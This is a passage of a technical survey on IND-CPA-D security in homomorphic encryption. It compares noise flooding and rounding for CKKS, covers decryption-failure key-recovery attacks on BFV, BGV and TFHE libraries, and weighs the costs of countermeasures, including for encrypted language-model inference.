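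Their objection clearly fits the experiment with 15 ciphertexts. It less obviously fits the other one, where Guo and colleagues say they deliberately kept the computation the same. According to *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures* (Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues, 2025), the objection is that the estimate assumes independent inputs, while the attacks rely on inputs that are not independent. On that reading, adding up many different ciphertexts and adding up copies of one ciphertext are different circuits even if the same code performs both, so a developer could easily overlook the distinction.

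Alexandru and colleagues agree that the attacks are legitimate under the general definition of IND-CPA-D, which lets the attacker choose any function. They object to the definition because it ignores what an application computes and often requires impractically large parameters.

### Application-aware security

Alexandru and colleagues propose defining security for a declared application. The developer specifies which computations the system will run, estimates their noise, and chooses parameters to suit. The guarantee covers only those computations, but it holds even if an attacker can choose messages and see decrypted results.

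The developer must ensure that the estimate covers every permitted use, including calculations that take the same ciphertext as input several times. The system must not share the result of any other computation. This restriction is hard to enforce unless the server is semi-honest or supplies the kind of proof described in the previous section.

HElib's *CKKS security* similarly says that a system must never decrypt invalid ciphertexts. Application-aware security goes further by also restricting which computations valid ciphertexts may come from. The ciphertexts in Guo and colleagues' attack were all valid, and they were dangerous only because they came from a computation the client had not planned for.

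Encrypted inference suits this model well. A provider normally runs one fixed network, so a developer can describe the whole computation before the first query. Changing the weights, the permitted range of inputs or the maximum prompt length would require a new estimate. A statistics service that lets researchers submit their own formulas fits much less well. It would have to either restrict the formulas or use worst-case bounds.

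### OpenFHE's two-phase mode

OpenFHE implements this approach with two modes for decrypting CKKS results, according to documentation that a user quotes in the forum thread *In CKKS, does OpenFHE always add the noise before decoding?*. NOISE_FLOODING_DECRYPT is more secure and has a security proof, but it "requires executing all computations twice". FIXED_NOISE_DECRYPT does not require the second run.

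In the noise-flooding mode, the developer first runs the program with the setting EXEC_NOISE_ESTIMATION to estimate how much noise the real computation will need. The developer then passes this estimate to a second run, with the setting EXEC_EVALUATION, which performs the encrypted computation.

According to Guo and colleagues, the first run uses a fresh key pair and suitable sample messages, and the library measures the noise in the imaginary parts of the result. PALISADE did the same, but it measured the very result that it was about to release. Because OpenFHE fixes its estimate beforehand, the amount of added noise no longer depends on the client's secret data. The standard deviation of the flooding noise is

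σ = √(12q) · 2^(ν/2) · σ_est

where σ_est is the estimated noise and ν, the statistical security parameter, is at least 30. For one result and ν = 30, the added noise is about 113,500 times the estimate, which takes 16.8 bits of precision. This is far less than the 46.79 bits in the worked example, mainly because ν is lower and there is only one result.

Developers can easily get the details wrong. In another forum thread, *Using NOISE_FLOODING_DECRYPT for CKKS in a multiparty setting*, a user tried the mode with ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. The reply explains that the 60 available bits cannot hold both the message and the flooding noise. It recommends the 128-bit version or a faster alternative, available since OpenFHE 1.5.0, that combines several smaller factors into one large scaling factor. It also says that developers can replace the encrypted data with worst-case values during the estimation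 run. This guards against unusually large inputs, but not against a server that runs a different function.

When several parties share the key, each adds noise to its part of the decryption. For the worst case, *Support for NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY in threshold CKKS?* recommends multiplying the noise estimate by the number of parties. With ten parties, that takes another 3.3 bits.

### Smaller noise against key recovery

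Bergamaschi and colleagues asked how much noise a client needs to add if every party follows the protocol. In their version of the IND-CPA-D game, the attacker corrupts an honest participant and sees everything that participant saw, including the randomness behind its ciphertexts. The attacker gets this view only after all computation has finished. Each computation starts from fresh, independent ciphertexts that no other computation uses. The client can then safely base the noise on typical error, because the attacker cannot create the correlations that Guo and colleagues relied on.

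The attacker must not be able to choose queries as it goes along. If it could see the randomness first, it could have the server combine the noisiest ciphertexts, and the actual error would exceed the estimate. The model therefore suits a study with a fixed plan much better than an interactive exchange.

Bergamaschi and colleagues then estimated how well the best known key-recovery attacks would work with different amounts of flooding. If the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the added noise is x times that of the noise already present, the loss is only

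½ log₂(x + 1) bits

Setting x to 1 reduces precision by half a bit, and setting it to 100 reduces it by 3.3 bits. With either setting, an attacker could guess the entire key after seeing enough results, and 100,000 results were enough for every set of parameters they considered. When they set x to the number of results the client would release, only attacks based on lattice reduction still had any effect, lowering the security level by a few bits at most. For 1,024 results, this setting reduces precision by five bits.

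Five bits is far fewer than 47, but the guarantee is also much weaker. The estimates cover particular key-recovery attacks, and a better attack could change them. They also do not rule out that an attacker could tell two messages apart. Bergamaschi and colleagues offer the estimates as a guide to choosing parameters and deciding when to replace a key, and explicitly do not recommend a specific noise level.

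Ogilvie (2025), in *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*, proves security with less added noise. Some of the reduction comes from tighter bounds on the security lost in each proof step, which lower the noise needed for both full IND-CPA-D and key-recovery security. Ogilvie also gives a way of adding noise that does not depend on the number of decryption queries, which removes the √q from the earlier formula.

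The largest savings come from examining where the noise originates. After a multiplication, the server usually rescales the ciphertext, which involves rounding. Rounding the first half of the ciphertext changes the decrypted value by r·s, where r is the rounding error and s is the secret key. Anyone with the ciphertexts can calculate r, so a decrypted result gives the attacker a linear hint about s. Adding noise blurs the hint. HintLWE is the problem of breaking learning with errors given such blurred hints, and cryptographers can relate its difficulty to that of the ordinary problem.

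When rescaling is the main source of noise, as it is in many practical computations, Ogilvie finds that giving up as little as two more bits can restore a high level of security against passive key recovery at standard parameters. This figure applies to KR-D, so two bits may not be enough to prevent an attacker from telling two inputs apart.

The two-bit figure also cannot apply to an unlimited number of results if the client draws noise of the same size independently each time, because Bergamaschi and colleagues found that even 3.3 bits would eventually fail. Before relying on the figure, a developer should establish how many results it covers and which source of noise dominates in the final step of the computation.

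### Rounding instead of flooding

A client can also remove the noisy digits. *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Costache and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach by modifying CKKS to return exact answers with the lowest digits rounded off.

Suppose the exact answer is always a multiple of 0.1 and the noise never exceeds 0.003. A decrypted value of 2.503 rounds to 2.5, which is the exact answer and does not depend on the noise. The attacker could have worked out 2.5 for itself, so the client can share the rounded value safely.

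Rounding fails if the noise is larger than expected. Let δ be the probability that the noise stays within its bound in one result. Bossuat and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees q results has an advantage of at most

Adv_D ≤ 1 − δ^q + Adv

where Adv is the advantage in the ordinary IND-CPA game. A failure probability of 2^−68 may be small enough if the only concern is a wrong answer, but 128-bit security requires about 2^−128. Widening the bound by roughly half achieves this, because large Gaussian errors are so rare.

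In one example, they apply 2x² − 1 twelve times in a row. To keep 20.19 bits of precision and allow 32,768 decryptions with 128-bit security, they raise the scaling factor from 2^45 to 2^52. This adds seven bits, compared with more than 81 in Li and colleagues' table for the same number of results and s = 128.

But the security proof applies only if every exact answer lies on the rounding grid. If the exact answer could be 2.5499, the noise would again determine whether the client reports 2.5 or 2.6. Bossuat and colleagues call circuits that avoid this problem correctable. Sums of whole numbers qualify, but a neural network's scores are real numbers and can fall anywhere. Even the function in their example would not generally stay on the grid for arbitrary real inputs, so the seven bits show how large the parameters must be but don't establish that the function's results are safe to share.

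They conjecture that suitable scaling could make any circuit correctable, but they leave this open. Applying the approach to neural networks would require showing how to do this scaling without losing the bits that rounding saves.

Their noise estimates are useful even without the rounding. They measured and modelled each operation as the Lattigo library performs it, and for bootstrapping the predicted standard deviation was within 0.01 bits of the measured one. Their estimator also accounts for repeated use of the same ciphertext, which blocks the attack that Guo and colleagues found. In the OpenFHE thread *How to compute the decryption error probability in CKKS*, one commenter called their work probably the most comprehensive of its kind, but added that nobody has yet built a complete tool for functional bootstrapping, which applies a function to a ciphertext while refreshing it.

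### The cost for small models and language models

Worst-case flooding seems practical for jointly trained models of moderate size. The largest handwriting classifier that Saengtong and colleagues trained fills about 1,600 ciphertexts. If the participants decrypted and shared all of them in each of 100 rounds, they would perform 160,000 decryptions. With s = 64 and a ring dimension of 8,192, the formula gives a loss of 49.4 bits, which is less than 3 bits more than in the worked example. Such a system would need high-precision arithmetic and probably a larger ring, but this is realistic because its computations are shallow.

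A language model is much harder to protect this way. To release scores accurate to 8 bits after flooding with 47 bits of noise, the client would need an encryption error below about 2^−55 of the answer. You et al. measured a relative error of 0.00035, or about 2^−11.5, after a full pass through Llama 3 8B. Some of that error may come from polynomial approximations, which flooding does not have to hide, but the gap is still very large.

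Greater precision would also require a larger modulus. Kanpak and Unat get 13 levels from each bootstrap. Adding 47 bits to the scaling factor at every level would lengthen their 1,465-bit modulus by about 610 bits, to roughly 2,075. That is well above the 1,750 or so that their ring dimension allows at 128-bit security. Bootstrapping would also have to be more precise, which would take still more bits.

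Language-model services seldom need to publish raw scores, though. A client that shares only the generated text has already discarded almost all the noise. Keeping the scores private uses no precision, so it will usually remain a more efficient way to exclude the attack than flooding. The case for flooding is much stronger for joint statistics and small shared models, where somebody has to see the numbers and there is enough spare precision to add the protective noise.

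## Whether exact encryption schemes avoid the problem

A developer who has to share decrypted results could avoid CKKS. BFV, BGV and TFHE round the noise away, and Li and Micciancio proved that seeing decrypted results does not help an attacker against an exact scheme. After the attack on CKKS, PALISADE's developers told users they could safely keep relying on IND-CPA for schemes with exact decryption.

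The lemma applies only if wrong decryptions are so rare that an attacker has no realistic chance of seeing one. In January 2024, two papers released a day apart reported that popular libraries did not meet this condition: *On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes* (Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, 2024) and *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Cheon, Choe and colleagues, 2024). Cheon co-invented CKKS and so has an interest in showing that its rivals share the weakness, but Checri and colleagues reached the same conclusion independently.

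### Why libraries allowed decryption errors

An exact scheme decrypts correctly as long as the noise stays below half the gap between neighbouring messages. A designer can leave enough room for the worst possible noise, or leave less room and accept a small probability of failure. Stehlé, a member of Cheon's team, says that most or all libraries left less room, with failure probabilities from 2^−15 (one in 32,768) to 2^−50 (about one in a quadrillion). This makes the computation faster, and developers considered IND-CPA enough for the main use of homomorphic encryption, in which only the client sees the results.

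Zama's TFHE-rs library is a typical case. In May 2024, Zama was still choosing the library's default parameters for IND-CPA security, with a failure probability of 2^−40 per bootstrap. An error in about one of every trillion bootstraps hardly matters for correctness, but that rate is far too high for 128-bit security.

The estimates could also be wrong. Cheon and colleagues point out that most implementations analysed errors heuristically, for example by assuming that the noises in different ciphertexts are independent. Guo and colleagues' attacks on noise flooding violated the same assumption.

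### What a failed decryption reveals

In the toy example of exact decryption, where 12,500 stood for 1.250, a noise of 6 would give 12,506. That rounds to 12,510, so the client would read 1.251. Anyone who knows the right answer is 1.250 can tell that the noise was at least 5.

A decrypted CKKS result gives an observer an exact equation for the key, whereas a decryption failure in an exact scheme gives only an inequality, because it shows that some combination of the key and other numbers exceeded a limit. Enough of these inequalities can still determine the key. A failure can also reveal data directly. If two possible inputs lead to the same answer but one causes failures more often, a failure suggests that the client encrypted that input.

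An attacker against an exact scheme often needs to know only that a result was wrong, which a client's retry would reveal. Stehlé concludes that the situation is "arguably worse for exact schemes", because the original attack on CKKS requires the decrypted numbers. He is right that the attacker needs to see less, but most attacks on exact schemes require a very large number of decryptions or bootstraps, while one CKKS result is usually enough to recover the key.

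### Attacks on BFV, BGV and TFHE libraries

Checri and colleagues tested five libraries. Their attacker has encryptions of messages it knows, chooses which ciphertexts the server adds together, and learns whether each result decrypts correctly. It never submits a ciphertext of its own making. The table gives some of their results, with each parameter set's security level against lattice attacks.

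| Library | Scheme | Security level, bits | Decryptions | Time to recover the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | BFV | 227 | 664,138 | 1 min 20 s |
| SEAL | BGV | 227 | 661,647 | 52 s |
| OpenFHE | BFV | 128 | 3,357,143 | 19 min 30 s |
| OpenFHE | BFV | 256 | 6,630,736 | 75 min 30 s |
| Lattigo | BFV | 217 | 326,947 | 1 min 25 s |
| TFHElib | TFHE | 128 | 146,072 | 0.2 s |
| HElib | BGV | 187 | – | Not recovered |

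Larger keys only slowed the attack down. HElib resisted the attack because it tracks a bound on the noise in every ciphertext and does not decrypt when the bound is too high. Checri and colleagues caution that an attacker might still narrow down the noise in HElib and reduce its security somewhat.

As in the experiments on CKKS, the researchers controlled both sides. A single client would have to reveal the outcome of hundreds of thousands of decryptions, which a query limit would prevent. Organisations that share a key are more exposed. Lattigo adds protective noise in that setting, but the default amount in version 5 was too small. With five parties, Checri and colleagues recovered the joint key in 18 minutes 20 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 40 seconds for an ordinary key with the same parameters.

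Cheon and colleagues broke OpenFHE's default version of BFV almost instantly, using only additions. The library's estimated failure probability for their computation was about 2^−227.5, but the result was wrong and exposed the noise. The estimate was based on noise growing in proportion to the number of additions, but the noise doubles at every step when each step adds the previous result to itself.

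A reply in the OpenFHE forum thread *2024/116 and 2024/127 Attacks* says the library does use worst-case bounds for addition. It attributes the problem to the way developers describe a computation to the library, which did not distinguish n additions of separate ciphertexts from n successive doublings. For the doublings, the developer should have entered 2^n. That explains the error, but a developer could hardly have been expected to know to do this.

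The team's attack on TFHE-rs was much less practical. They simulated it for the default failure probability of 2^−40 and found that 256 failures would be enough to recover the key. An attacker would need about 2^48 (281 trillion) bootstraps to see that many failures, and Stehlé estimates that running them would take roughly 65,000 years on one processor.

### Whether overflowing the noise counts as an attack

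Bernard, Joye and colleagues (2025), in *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, do not consider Checri and colleagues' scenario an attack. They argue that an honest computation includes a bootstrap wherever the noise would otherwise grow too large, so a computation that lets the noise overflow is not honest. All four work or worked at Zama, so they have a stake in the question. Like the argument for application-aware security, theirs suits a fixed neural network better than a service whose users write their own formulas, unless the software enforces the noise limit, as HElib does.

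The argument does not apply to the simulated attack on TFHE-rs, because that attack uses ordinary bootstraps within the library's supported limits and exploits the rare ones that fail. Bernard and colleagues accept this attack as a real problem, and their paper is largely about how to prevent it.

### Making failures negligible

If the failure probability is small enough, the attacker never sees an error and the equivalence lemma applies again. The failure probability then becomes a security parameter, like key size. Zama's *Security and cryptography* now gives a default failure probability of at most 2^−128 for TFHE-rs and describes it as protection against IND-CPA-D attacks. Developers who need only IND-CPA can choose 2^−64.

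For Gaussian noise, a failure probability of 2^−64 puts the limit 9.16 standard deviations from the centre. A probability of 2^−128 puts it at 13.11, only 43 per cent further out, but Zama estimates that this change would normally at least double the computation time. Much of the error in TFHE comes from modulus switching, a step in bootstrapping that rounds the ciphertext to a coarser scale. A larger ring dimension makes that scale finer, but the dimension must be a power of two, so a designer who needs slightly more margin may have to double the dimension.

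Bernard and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this. Even without the key, anyone can calculate the rounding errors in a ciphertext and predict how much they are likely to disturb the message. If the predicted disturbance is too large, the server adds an encryption of zero, which changes the rounding errors but not the message, and tries again. An average of about 50 tries reduces the failure probability from 2^−64 to 2^−128. Each try takes about 1/150,000 as long as the main step in bootstrapping, so 50 tries add about 0.03 per cent to that step. Zama reports a slowdown of around 10 per cent for the version of TFHE-rs that uses this method.

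BFV can be more expensive to protect. Checri and colleagues calculated the parameters that OpenFHE would need for a failure probability of 2^−128, assuming that it also blocked decryption of overly noisy ciphertexts:

| Successive multiplications | Modulus before, bits | Modulus after, bits | Time per multiplication, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 131 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 180 | 181 | 1.00 |
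| 3 | 180 | 237 | 2.96 |
| 4 | 240 | 289 | 1.35 |
| 9 | 360 | 570 | 3.93 |

The largest increases occur where the longer modulus forces the ring dimension to double. These figures are probably pessimistic because they use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any noise distribution but puts the limit at 2^64 standard deviations instead of 13.11. A designer who assumed Gaussian noise could leave much less room for noise, but would need good evidence for that assumption, since unjustified assumptions about noise were part of the original problem.

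*Achieving CPAD security for BFV* (Bultel, Checri and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that tracks which ciphertexts depend on each other, so that it can use average-case estimates where they are valid and worst-case estimates elsewhere. The software chooses the parameters automatically and adds protective noise to results, so even an exact scheme may use a form of noise flooding.

A failure probability of 2^−128 is too small to measure by running a computation until it fails. *Concrete Estimation of Correctness and IND-CPA-D Security for FHE* (Ballandras, Orfila and Tap, 2026) estimates it with importance splitting, which breaks a very rare event into a series of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. Experiments on TFHE bootstrapping indicate that the usual Gaussian model overestimates the risk of failure, which supports Zama's parameters. But the failure probability also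 depends on the hardware. Optalysys, which is developing an accelerator for TFHE, found that the default processor settings gave a failure probability above 2^−128 on its device.

### Key recovery from relaxed bootstrapping

A negligible failure probability does not protect every exact scheme. *Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping* (Liu and Wang, 2024) proposed a new way to bootstrap BGV and BFV ciphertexts. Ordinary bootstrapping for these schemes is slow and only refreshes the ciphertext. The relaxed version has a weaker correctness guarantee, which allows it to run orders of magnitude faster and apply a function to the message without extra computation.

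The next year, the two inventors and a colleague broke it. *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping* (Liu, Wang and Fisch, 2025) reports recovering the secret key within 10 minutes for every existing construction of this type, and within one minute for some. The attack exploits the error from modulus switching and works even when bootstrapping fails with only negligible probability, so stricter parameters of the kind Zama adopted would not prevent it.

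This is consistent with the equivalence lemma, because a relaxed bootstrap can meet its own definition of correctness without meeting the lemma's stricter one. A developer who reads that a scheme fails with probability 2^−128 therefore needs to know what its designers count as a failure.

Liu and colleagues also provide a fix, a new modulus-switching procedure that adds essentially no overhead. They say it stops all existing IND-CPA-D attacks based on modulus-switching errors, including their own. Systems that adopt it can therefore keep the speed of relaxed bootstrapping.

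### Attackers who know or choose the randomness

Liu and colleagues argue that even IND-CPA-D can be too weak for some applications with passive attackers. They propose IND-CPA-DR, in which the attacker also learns randomness that the IND-CPA-D game keeps hidden. In joint training, for instance, every participant knows the randomness it used to encrypt its own data. It can use this randomness, together with a decrypted result, to try to learn about the others' data while still following the protocol.

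Bernard and colleagues define a different notion, sIND-CPA-D, in which the attacker can choose the randomness used to encrypt messages it already knows. For example, a participant might encrypt the same value repeatedly and keep only the ciphertexts whose errors add up instead of cancelling. These ciphertexts are all well formed, so a proof of correct encryption would not reveal the selection. For suitable schemes, including typical versions of TFHE, the server can counter this attack by re-randomising every input before computing.

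### What CKKS and exact schemes need before results are shared

CKKS can also fail outright. Its bootstrapping approximates a function over a limited range, and an input outside that range produces nonsense. Stehlé gives failure probabilities between 2^−22 and 2^−57, with OpenFHE as an example. Kanpak and Unat's language model needs 1,072 bootstraps per token, so if each failed with probability 2^−22, the model would produce nonsense about once every 3,900 tokens. Noise flooding does not solve this problem, so CKKS also needs a negligible failure probability.

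| | CKKS | BFV and BGV | TFHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in a correct result | Present | Rounded away | Rounded away |
| Needed before sharing results | Noise flooding and a negligible failure probability | Negligible failure probability for the whole computation, including reused ciphertexts | Negligible failure probability for every bootstrap |
| Reported cost | 46.79 bits of precision for 1,024 results in Li and colleagues' example | Multiplication up to 3.9 times slower | About 10 per cent slower |

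Exact schemes have a clear advantage when organisations want to publish counts or sums of whole numbers, because the totals lose no precision. These computations also need few multiplications, and Checri and colleagues estimate that protecting BFV for one or two successive multiplications adds at most 9 per cent to the time of each.

Checri and colleagues also doubt that CKKS is attractive when several parties share a key, because the noise added for protection would make 64-bit results unusable. They are too pessimistic about shallow computations that use 128-bit arithmetic.

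*General Functional Bootstrapping using CKKS* describes CKKS as significantly faster than BFV, BGV and TFHE-type schemes for many private machine-learning applications. If only the client sees the results and the server cannot observe the client's reactions, moving a language model to an exact scheme would give up this speed to prevent an attack that the threat model already excludes. An exact scheme also would not protect against a server that sends specially made ciphertexts.

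Developers can also combine the two approaches. In the OpenFHE thread *Question about the design idea of FBT*, a reply describes a method that encodes messages exactly, much as BFV does, and uses CKKS only inside the bootstrapping step. The result is exact and free of the usual CKKS noise, provided that the failure probability is negligible. A classifier could use this method to return an exact label, but its scores would also have to be exact, or noise could still change the label when the top scores are nearly tied.
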